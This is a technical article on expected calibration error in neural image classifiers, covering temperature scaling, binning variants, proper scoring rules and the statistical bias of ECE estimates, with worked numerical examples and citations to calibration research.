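# Expected calibration error in image classifiers, and whether label smoothing and other regularisers reduce it

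## What it means for a classifier's confidence to be right

An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, ship or abnormal cell. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. Users tend to read the confidence as the chance that the answer is correct. A classifier is calibrated if that reading is accurate, so that predictions with confidence 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. A classifier is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Researchers try to reduce the gap by changing how they train the network or by correcting its probabilities afterwards.

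### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one unnormalised score for each class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. If three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network predicts the first class, and its confidence is the largest softmax output, 0.936.

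Softmax returns positive numbers that add up to one for any logits, including those of an untrained network, so this arithmetic alone does not make 0.936 the chance of being right. Any meaning the numbers have comes from the loss that training minimises.

That loss is normally cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. (On test data it is usually called negative log-likelihood, or NLL.) In the example the loss is 0.07 if the first class is the true one and 3.07 if the second is, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a confident correct answer takes away. Suppose that 80% of the images of a certain blurry kind show cats and the rest show dogs. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 on all of them has an average loss of 0.50. At 0.95 the average rises to 0.64, and at 0.6 it is 0.59. The loss is lowest when the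 probability matches the true proportion of cats. This holds in general, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: expected NLL is lowest if and only if the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, that accuracy lacks this property. It counts a correct answer the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

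With unlimited data, training with cross-entropy would produce calibrated networks. But each training image has a single label, such as "cat", and the loss on that image keeps falling as the predicted probability of "cat" rises towards 1. A large network can raise its confidence towards 1 on almost every training image, which is one reason its confidence on new images is often too high.

### Perfect calibration and the reliability diagram

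The formal definition is short. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues say that no practical classifier meets this condition exactly, and that nobody could verify it directly if one did. Confidence varies continuously, so a finite test set contains few or no predictions at exactly 0.8, and evaluators have to group predictions with confidence close to 0.8.

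Calibration is therefore a property of a classifier on a particular set of images. A single prediction made with 0.8 confidence is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was the wrong number. Calibration is also a fairly weak virtue on its own. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence always equals its overall accuracy. A classifier that is right on 76% of images and assigns 0.76 confidence to every prediction meets the definition, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell which predictions to doubt.

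The definition also covers only the top class. Stricter versions require the probabilities of all classes to be calibrated, either separately or jointly. A dermatologist may care more about the 5% that a network assigns to melanoma than about the 90% it assigns to a harmless mole, and calibrated confidence in the top class does not guarantee that the melanoma probability is calibrated.

A reliability diagram compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy on real predictions. It groups the test predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. If the predictions in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.86 and only 71% of them are correct, the point lies 0.15 below the diagonal, and the classifier is overconfident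 in that range. Points above the diagonal mean underconfidence. The same classifier can be both, for instance overconfident in the highest bins and underconfident in lower ones.

A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. A wide gap at 0.5 hardly matters if almost all predictions are above 0.95, so it helps to print a histogram of the confidences beside the diagram. Guo and colleagues did this for two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a newer 110-layer network. LeNet's bars roughly followed the diagonal. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy and its bars fell below the diagonal. These two diagrams did much to convince researchers that modern networks were poorly calibrated. They date from 2017, and newer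 networks may not err in the same direction.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. For the three-class example, it works out as follows.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.997 | 0.936 | 0.736 |
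| Second | 1 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.164 |
| Third | 0 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.100 |

Dividing the logits by T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A larger T brings them closer together, and as T grows without limit, each approaches one over the number of classes. A T below 1 moves the top probability towards 1. Dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

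Fitting T requires labelled images that were not used in training, and it assumes they come from the same source as the images the classifier will meet later. One keeps the network's weights fixed and picks the T that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out images. Suppose many of those images have the logits above, and the true class is the first in 74% of these cases, the second in 16% and the third in 10%. Their average loss is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2, so the best T is near 2. This lowers the confidence from 0.936 to about 0.74, in line with the accuracy. Guo and colleagues report that the search takes a fraction of a second and that the fitted T cut the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

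Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence on every image with the same number, T. A T above 1 lowers every confidence and a T below 1 raises every confidence, so temperature scaling can't fully correct a network that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

Temperature scaling can also change which of two images has the higher confidence, but only when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has logits (1, 0, −10) and another has (1.8, 0, 0). At T = 1, their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. At T = 2, they are 0.62 and 0.55. The order changes because the second image has two plausible alternatives to the top class, while the first has only one.

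Temperature scaling is one form of post-hoc calibration, which corrects a trained network's probabilities without changing its weights. The raw ECE is the ECE before any such correction.

### The datasets and the networks

Most of the evidence on calibration comes from three public collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images in each, according to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Neither comes with a separate set for fitting a temperature, so researchers hold back some of the training images. Guo and colleagues held back 5,000.

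ImageNet is much larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in general use, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists the classes as covering animals, plants, foods, tools and scenery such as lakesides. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds. Telling one terrier from another is harder than telling a frog from a truck, so a classifier's confidence should often be low.

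Convolutional networks, one of the two broad families of networks, slide small filters across the image, so each layer combines neighbouring pixels and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the shortcuts because plain networks got worse with depth. On ImageNet, their 34-layer plain network made more errors than their 18-layer one, but with shortcuts the 34-layer network made fewer. They also trained a 152-layer version. The number in a name like ResNet-50 is its number of layers. DenseNet, another convolutional design, passes the output of each layer to all later layers in the same block.

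A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words, in layers where each patch can use information from every other. Very little about the geometry of images is built in, so the network has to learn it from data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets. After training on 14 to 300 million images, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

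A regulariser is any change to training meant to limit overfitting, which is fitting the training images in ways that do not carry over to new ones. To improve results from the smaller datasets, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tuned three regularisers: weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and label smoothing, which takes a share α of the target probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all classes. People adopted these techniques mainly to improve accuracy, and any change in confidence was a side effect.

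### What calibrated confidence is for

In the standard example, a network reads a medical scan, and the scan goes to a doctor if the network's confidence is low. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis largely about medical images, warns that skipping human review because of a confident but wrong prediction can have disastrous consequences. Guo and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network has low confidence about whether something is in the road.

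Calibration lets someone choose the confidence threshold in advance. A clinic willing to accept one error in fifty among the scans that no doctor checks can set the threshold at 0.98, provided that predictions made with 0.98 confidence are correct 98% of the time. If the network is overconfident, this threshold lets through more errors than the clinic agreed to accept. If it is underconfident, errors stay below that limit, but doctors have to check scans they did not need to see.

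Referral also depends on whether the mistakes fall among the low-confidence predictions. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, separate this property from calibration on 917 images of cervical cells, which their networks sorted into normal and abnormal. They trained two small transformers, applied temperature scaling to each, and compared the better one with an ensemble that averaged both networks' probabilities. The ensemble was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 3.4% against 2.5%. Yet when they ranked all test predictions by confidence, the ensemble made no mistake in the top 72.8%, while the single network's first mistake came after 18.3%. The position of the first mistake could easily change with so few images, but a broader measure of ranking, which averages the error rate over all possible cut-offs, also favoured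 the ensemble in all five splits of the data. A low ECE therefore shows that confidence closely matches accuracy on average, but not that a classifier will refer the right cases.

Textbook advice tends to favour the view that regularised training can produce well-calibrated confidences. Valdenegro-Toro's notes present label smoothing as a way to reduce overconfidence, on the grounds that a network trained only on targets of 0 and 1 learns to output little else. They also describe better calibration as a benefit of mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

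The cervical-cell networks show why the advice needs checking. Albzour and Lam trained both with label smoothing at α = 0.1, and both were underconfident. Temperature scaling raised their confidence, with fitted temperatures of 0.655 and 0.587, and cut the better network's ECE from 5.3% to 2.5%. Albzour and Lam did not train the same networks without smoothing, so it is unclear whether smoothing caused the underconfidence. But a regulariser that lowers confidence can lower it too far, and whether it helps depends on how overconfident the network would have been without it.

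If fitting a single temperature, which takes under a second, removes most of the calibration error from an ordinary network, then a regulariser that halves the raw ECE may offer the user no additional benefit. Each technique should therefore be judged separately on whether it lowers the raw ECE and whether any advantage remains after every network in the comparison has had its own temperature fitted.

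## How expected calibration error is defined and computed

A reliability diagram shows a separate gap between confidence and accuracy for each bin, and ECE condenses these gaps into one number. The underlying quantity is an average over all the predictions a classifier would make on images of a given kind:

E[ |P(correct | confidence) − confidence| ]

P(correct | confidence) is the share of correct answers among predictions with the same confidence, and E denotes the average over the confidences the classifier produces. If a classifier is right on 72% of the images where its confidence is 0.80, those images contribute a gap of 0.08 to the average. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected calibration error of zero. Evaluators usually approximate this average by grouping predictions into confidence bins, as in the diagram.

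### The binned formula

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, introduced the binned version to compare ways of correcting two-class classifiers. For M bins and n test predictions it is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(m) is their average confidence. Each bin counts in proportion to the number of predictions it holds.

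The 2015 definition grouped cases into bins by the predicted probability of the positive class, then compared that probability with the share of positive cases in each bin. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that this left open how to place the bins and how to handle more than two classes. Guo and colleagues (2017) settled both points by using bins of equal width and only the probability of the predicted class. Most papers on image classifiers now report this version of ECE, typically with 10 to 20 bins.

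The two versions can disagree even when there are only two classes. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on half the images, of which 95% show cats, and 0.1 on the other half, of which 15% show cats. The 2015 version has a gap of 0.05 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.05. In the 2017 version, every prediction has confidence 0.9, whether it is "cat" or "not cat", so all the images fall in one bin. The network is right on 95% of one group and 85% of the other, so its overall accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero.

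The name ECE is used for both the ideal average and its binned estimate. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that this is why several authors take the E to stand for "estimated" or "empirical".

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into three bins.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
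|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Middle | 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| High | 500 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.075, or 7.5%. The high bin contributes nearly half of this because it holds half the predictions, even though the middle bin has a wider gap.

The widest gap, 0.10, is the maximum calibration error (MCE), which Naeini and colleagues defined alongside ECE. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst case may matter more than the average, but it is very sensitive to bins with few predictions. Adding one wrong prediction with confidence 0.40, alone in its bin, would raise the MCE from 0.10 to 0.40 but change the ECE by less than 0.001.

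All three bins are overconfident. The average confidence over the 1,000 predictions is 0.82 and the accuracy is 0.745, so the difference is again 0.075. Whenever every bin errs in the same direction, ECE equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and a single correction that lowers every confidence can remove much of the error. Suppose there are only two classes and all predictions in a bin have the same confidence. Temperature scaling with T = 1.6 then changes the three confidences to 0.53, 0.67 and 0.90, and the ECE falls to 0.012. It does not fall to zero because the bins need different temperatures. A large drop like this is common but not guaranteed, since the fitted T minimises log loss rather than ECE. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) also states that temperature scaling does not reduce ECE in every case.

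Accuracy also limits how large the ECE of an overconfident network can be. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a network that is right on 96% of images can be overconfident by at most 0.04 on average, and one that is right on 70% by at most 0.30. An ECE of 0.03 is therefore close to the worst possible overconfidence for the first network but a fairly good result for the second.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

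Each gap is the difference between two averages, so errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel. Suppose the high bin consists of two equal halves, one with an average confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.99, and the other with an average confidence of 1.00, after rounding, and an accuracy of 0.81. Together they average 0.97 and 0.90, as in the table. If each half gets its own bin, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.19. The ECE rises from 0.075 to 0.100 and the MCE from 0.10 to 0.19, although the predictions are the same.

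Splitting a bin can raise the ECE computed on a given set of predictions or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. A single bin for all predictions gives the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which Lane notes can be zero for a poorly calibrated classifier. Nixon and colleagues warn that when errors within a bin can offset each other, it is hard to judge whether a technique has improved calibration or only increased this offsetting. Very narrow bins reduce the offsetting but hold few predictions, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy.

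It helps to report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average absolute error is the sum of an overconfident part and an underconfident part. With the high bin split, these are 0.0875 and 0.0125. Their sum is the ECE of 0.100, and their difference, 0.075, is how much average confidence exceeds accuracy. Temperature scaling moves every confidence in the same direction, so in the two-class case T = 1.6 would lower the confidence of the underconfident half of that bin from 0.94 to about 0.85, further from its accuracy of 0.99.

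### Variants of the measure

**Equal-mass bins.** Networks tend to make most of their predictions with high confidence, so one or two equal-width bins often account for most of the ECE. Equal-mass binning instead sorts the predictions by confidence and cuts the list into groups of equal size. In the example, four groups of 250 would separate the two halves of the high bin. If the predictions in the middle bin are all alike, the four gaps are 0.06, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.19, which average 0.100. But a group may span a wide range of confidence where predictions are sparse. Here the lowest group mixes predictions at 0.55 with others at 0.75. Papers call this measure adaptive ECE or adaptive calibration error, although Nixon and colleagues used the latter name for a version that also covers every class.

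Some researchers square each gap, take the weighted average and then the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The original three bins give 0.077, close to their ECE of 0.075. With the high bin split, the result is 0.115, higher than the ECE of 0.100 because the gap of 0.19 now dominates. Without the square root, the measure corresponds to one part of the Brier score, described below.

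**Classwise ECE.** To check the probabilities of all K classes, evaluators bin the test images separately for each class k by the probability the network gives to that class. They then compare the average probability in each bin with the share of its images that belong to class k:

classwise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (nₘₖ / n) × |share(m, k) − prob(m, k)|

This measure would detect that a network consistently gives too little probability to melanoma, even if melanoma is rarely its top class. It is usually much smaller than ordinary ECE because most class probabilities are close to zero. In Lane's example, a probability of 0.001 for something that happens 1% of the time is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009. Nixon and colleagues therefore also tested versions that drop very small probabilities. They called the classwise measure static calibration error, but *A Note on "Assessing Generalization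 of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that a widely used implementation computes something different under that name.

The choice of ECE variant can change which correction method scores better. In 2019 Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, a post-hoc method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar predictions on held-out images. On ImageNet it cut the ECE of a convolutional network from 6.7% to 1.5%, but when they measured the error separately for each class, it fell only from 22.4% to 18.1%. Fitting the correction class by class lowered the class-by-class error to 15.6% but raised the ordinary ECE to 8.3%, which is worse than with no correction. Each correction did better on the measure that matched how it was fitted, although the class-by-class figures probably include a good deal of noise, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class.

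The strictest form of calibration requires the whole probability vector to be correct. Among images that receive the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% should belong to the first class, 30% to the second and 10% to the third. Suppose the network gives every image these probabilities, but the actual shares are 60%, 10% and 30%. The confidence of 0.6 matches the accuracy, so the ECE is zero. The classwise ECE is 0.13, the average of the gaps for the three classes (0, 0.2 and 0.2). The whole-vector error is the sum of these gaps, 0.4.

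Whole-vector calibration implies both of the weaker kinds, but Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that neither of those implies it. It is also very hard to measure with bins, because dividing every class probability into intervals produces so many combinations that most contain no test images. This is largely why researchers measure calibration for the top class instead, although newer estimators work without bins.

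### What a low ECE leaves out

A classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.76 has an ECE of zero if 76% of its predictions are correct. A program could also score zero without looking at the images, by always naming the most common class with a confidence equal to that class's frequency. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, observes that the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it, though not a very informative one. ECE should therefore be reported with a measure that also rewards telling images apart.

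Proper losses do both. The two in common use are log loss, also called cross-entropy or NLL, and the Brier score, which meteorologists adopted in the 1950s. The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Some definitions also divide by the number of classes. For the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the sum is 0.007 if the first class is the true one and 1.78 if the second is. The sum never exceeds 2 for a single prediction, whereas log loss has no upper limit.

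The expected value of any proper loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. Both are defined over groups of images that receive the same predicted probabilities p, where c is the actual share of each class in the group. The calibration error depends on how far p is from c. The refinement error depends only on c, and it is large if the group is a mixture of classes.

| Loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
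|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Σₖ (pₖ − cₖ)² | Σₖ cₖ(1 − cₖ) |
| Log loss | Σₖ cₖ log(cₖ / pₖ) | −Σₖ cₖ log cₖ |

Averaging each column over all groups and adding the two averages gives the expected loss. Meteorologists had long split the Brier score this way, and Bröcker proved that the same split works for every strictly proper loss (one minimised only by the true probabilities) with any finite number of classes.

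The algebra is short if one scores only the confidence p against whether the prediction was right. If a share c of the predictions in a group are correct, the average squared error is

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

For the original three bins, again assuming that all predictions in a bin are alike, the calibration error is 0.006 and the refinement error is 0.163, which gives a Brier score of 0.169. A classifier with the same accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.745 would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.190, all of it refinement error.

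For the same gaps, the high bin accounts for about 76% of the calibration error under log loss and about 41% under the Brier score, because a small change in probability near certainty is a large change in the odds. A network that is overconfident mainly in its most confident predictions will therefore look worse on log loss than on ECE.

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) interpret refinement error as the loss that remains after the best possible post-hoc correction, and calibration error as the loss that this correction removes. In the example, the best correction replaces the three confidences with 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90. Temperature scaling leaves the refinement error unchanged, because images that had different probabilities before dividing by T still have different probabilities afterwards. Regularisers can change both errors, so separating the two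 is useful for judging them.

A classifier can be very accurate but poorly calibrated. Naeini and colleagues trained a support vector machine on simulated two-class data. It was 99% accurate and ranked the cases almost perfectly, but its ECE was 0.14. A post-hoc correction reduced the ECE to 0.00 (to two decimal places) without lowering the accuracy.

Refinement error arises because some images are too blurred for any classifier to identify, and some contain useful information that the network's output does not capture. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates these two sources by adding a term for information loss, the difference between the best prediction possible from the network's output and the best possible from the image. Post-hoc correction of the output cannot recover this lost information.

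A low total loss does not guarantee a low calibration error. Bröcker notes that a poorly calibrated forecast can score better than a well-calibrated one if it separates the outcomes well enough. Evaluators also have to estimate the two parts of the loss from a test set, by grouping similar predictions or fitting a correction. Without this step, if every image receives different probabilities, each group contains one image, c is always 0 or 1, and the formula counts the entire loss as calibration error.

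### One label per image

All these calculations count a prediction as correct if it matches the recorded label. Many datasets settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, so an image that 70% of people call a cat and 30% call a dog is labelled a cat. A network that assigns "cat" a confidence of 0.7 on many such images then looks underconfident, although its confidence matches the share of annotators who chose "cat".

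Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compared the usual ECE, computed on majority labels, with ECE computed on test labels drawn at random in proportion to the annotators' opinions. They built artificial data with three clusters of points, one of which had uncertain labels, 70% one class and 30% another. Temperature scaling on the majority labels cut the usual ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the ECE on the randomly drawn labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raised confidence on the uncertain points as well as the clear ones.

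A milder version of the problem appears in real photographs. About 51 people had labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A ResNet-50 had an ECE of 5.0% against randomly drawn annotator labels, and temperature scaling on the majority labels lowered it only to 4.3%. Fitting the temperature to the full distribution of annotator labels raised T from 2.03 to 3.18 and lowered the ECE to 1.5%. Fitting it to one randomly chosen annotator's label per image worked about as well.

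Annotators' votes can be a worse standard than the true class. If most people mistake a blurred dog for a cat, someone who wants to identify the animal still needs confidence that matches the true class. For a skin lesion, a later biopsy may settle the doctors' disagreement. Without such a check, an ECE based on majority labels measures how well confidence matches the chance that the majority chose the predicted class, which can differ from the chance that the next expert would choose it.

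## How far an ECE estimate can be trusted

A published ECE is an estimate from a finite test set. Overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel within a bin make it too low, while chance gaps between confidence and accuracy make it too high, even for a perfectly calibrated network.

### Errors that binning hides

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true calibration error, whatever bins are used. For any fixed set of bins, the paper also constructs a case in which opposite errors cancel within every bin, making the binned error zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

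They also looked for hidden error in a real network, VGG16, an older convolutional design that correctly classified 64.3% of ImageNet images. They recalibrated it on 20,000 validation images with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the confidences. They then used 5,000 images to place equal-mass bins and 25,000 to measure the root-mean-square calibration error. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins suggested that it was at least twice that. They concluded that scaling methods, including temperature scaling, leave networks less calibrated than the literature reports. But some of the increase may be noise, because finer bins hold fewer images. They obtained confidence intervals by resampling the test images, which does not remove that effect.

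### Errors that chance adds

The upward bias is easiest to derive for the squared version of ECE. Let C be the confidence of a prediction, and let A be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The observed gap in bin m is the average of C − A over its nₘ predictions. Its expected value is the true gap g, and its variance is V[C − A] / nₘ. The expected square of any random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so

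E[observed gap²] = g² + V[C − A] / nₘ

The squared ECE gives each bin a weight of nₘ / n. The nₘ cancels, and each bin adds V[C − A] / n to the total, however many images it holds:

bias = (1/n) Σₘ V[C − A | bin m]

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give this derivation and then split the variance into parts:

V[C − A] = α(1 − α)(1 − 2δ) + V[C]

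Here α is the accuracy in the bin, and δ is the average confidence of its correct predictions minus that of its wrong ones. (The lemma as printed has 1 − δ, but its derivation gives 1 − 2δ.) In a narrow bin the confidences are nearly equal, so δ and V[C] are close to zero and the variance is about α(1 − α). This equals 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7 and 0.02 at 0.98.

The bias of ordinary ECE, which averages absolute gaps, has no equally simple formula, but it is easy to approximate for a perfectly calibrated network, whose true ECE is zero. Suppose such a network makes 10,000 predictions with confidences near 0.7, and an evaluator sorts them into 15 equal-mass bins of about 667. The gap in each bin is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation √(0.21/667) = 0.018. The average absolute value of such a variable is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected ECE is 0.014.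 With 100 bins of 100 predictions, the standard deviation is 0.046 and the expected ECE is 0.037.

This noise floor is lower for larger test sets and for confidences close to 1, as the same calculation shows.

| Test images | Confidences near | Floor with 15 bins | Floor with 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 50,000 | 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
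| 50,000 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Many published differences between calibration methods are of this size. Guo and colleagues reported that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, measured on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100. The drop was certainly real, but a perfectly calibrated network with a similar spread of confidences might well score about 1%, so the remaining 1.3% is weak evidence of miscalibration.

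ECE estimates from small medical datasets are less reliable. Albzour and Lam's ECEs of 3.4% and 2.5% came from a collection of 917 cervical-cell images. Even if all 917 had been used for testing, a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences near 0.95 would show an ECE of about 1.8% on average, using ten equally filled bins. The difference between their two classifiers may be due to chance.

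Subtracting the floor from an ECE estimate does not give the true ECE, because noise inflates the estimate less when the true gaps are wider. In the example with 15 bins and confidences near 0.7, a network with a true gap of 0.01 in every bin would score 0.016 on average, compared with 0.014 for a perfectly calibrated network. With a true gap of 0.05 it would score 0.050, because chance rarely changes the sign of so wide a gap and the errors average out. Noise therefore matters little when raw outputs are badly calibrated, but it can hide most of the difference between two networks after temperature scaling.

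*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern with more realistic confidences. They fitted a distribution to the confidences of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, drew predictions from it, and generated correct and wrong answers from a calibration curve they had chosen, so they knew the true error. Across a million simulated test sets of 200 predictions each, ECE estimates with the usual 15 equal-width bins were large for a perfectly calibrated model. The bias was largest when the true error was zero. They also found that the number of bins that minimises the bias grows with the size of the test set.

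### When the number of bins reverses a result

The bias depends on accuracy, so it can distort comparisons between networks as well as raise every score. Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets of different sizes and amounts of training on ImageNet, after fitting a temperature to each. ECE was nearly linear in classification error, but the direction of the relationship depended on the number of bins. Less accurate networks have more variance in each bin, so adding bins raises their ECE more. From the same predictions, an evaluator could conclude that more accurate networks are worse calibrated if they used few bins, or better calibrated if they used many.

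The bias can differ even between networks with the same accuracy. For a perfectly calibrated network and equal-mass bins, the bias of the squared ECE is M/n times the average of c(1 − c), where c is the confidence. This average is the refinement error of the confidences under the Brier score. Suppose one network gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8, while another gives half its predictions 0.99 and the other half 0.61. If both are perfectly calibrated, both are right 80% of the time, but the average of c(1 − c) is 0.16 for the first and 0.12 for the second. A regulariser that only made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart would therefore appear to improve calibration slightly.

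If the gap between confidence and accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, theory gives a rough guide to the number of bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) bounds the error of an ECE estimate made from n images and M equal-width bins. The bound has one part for the miscalibration that binning hides, which shrinks like 1/M, and another for sampling noise, which grows like √(M/n). The two balance when M is proportional to the cube root of n, which is about 22 for 10,000 images and 37 for 50,000, ignoring constants. The bound then shrinks like one over the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many images.

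### Better bins and debiasing

*Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that Nixon and colleagues drew attention to the bias of binned estimates in 2019 and proposed adaptive bins as a remedy. Roelofs and colleagues confirmed in simulations that equal-mass bins are less biased than equal-width ones. Because image classifiers' confidences are mostly near 1, equal-width binning leaves many of the middle bins, where correctness varies most, with only a few images each. Equal-mass binning places most of the bins near 1, where correctness varies little. This lowers the noise floor for these classifiers but does not eliminate it. The floors in the table above already assume equal-mass bins.

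Debiasing subtracts an estimate of the noise. Meteorologists developed the method for the squared error, and it replaces each squared gap by

(acc(m) − conf(m))² − acc(m)(1 − acc(m)) / (nₘ − 1)

In a bin of 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.75, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the expected noise is 0.0019. Debiasing subtracts the noise, leaving 0.0006. If the accuracy were 0.72, the result would be −0.0016. Negative results are useful because they offset bins in which chance made the gap too wide. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this offsetting, the number of test images needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number of bins itself. Debiasing does not correct for errors that cancel inside a bin.

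Roelofs and colleagues proposed another estimator, the sweep. It starts with one equal-mass bin and adds bins until one has lower accuracy than the bin before it, then goes back to the previous number of bins. The reasoning is that a network's accuracy should increase with its confidence, so a dip is probably noise. In their simulations, the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, and the sweep did better for miscalibrated ones.

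They also tested whether a better estimator leads to better decisions. For each of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, they chose among three post-hoc corrections: temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Using the standard ECE, they chose the best correction for three of the ten networks, about as many as by random guessing. Using the sweep, they chose it for seven. The sample is small, and because the true errors of real networks are unknown, the best correction was judged using smooth curves fitted to the same kind of data.

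### Fitting a curve to the test data

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, observe that computing binned ECE already involves fitting a curve to the test data. In each bin, a line of slope 1 is fitted to the labels by least squares, and its height above or below the diagonal is the bin's gap between accuracy and mean confidence. The number of bins is therefore a setting of the fitted model, and an evaluator can choose it by cross-validation, fitting on part of the test data, checking the fit on the rest, and repeating with the parts exchanged. The evaluator can also replace the separate line segments with any curve from post-hoc calibration, such as isotonic regression or a continuous piecewise linear curve.

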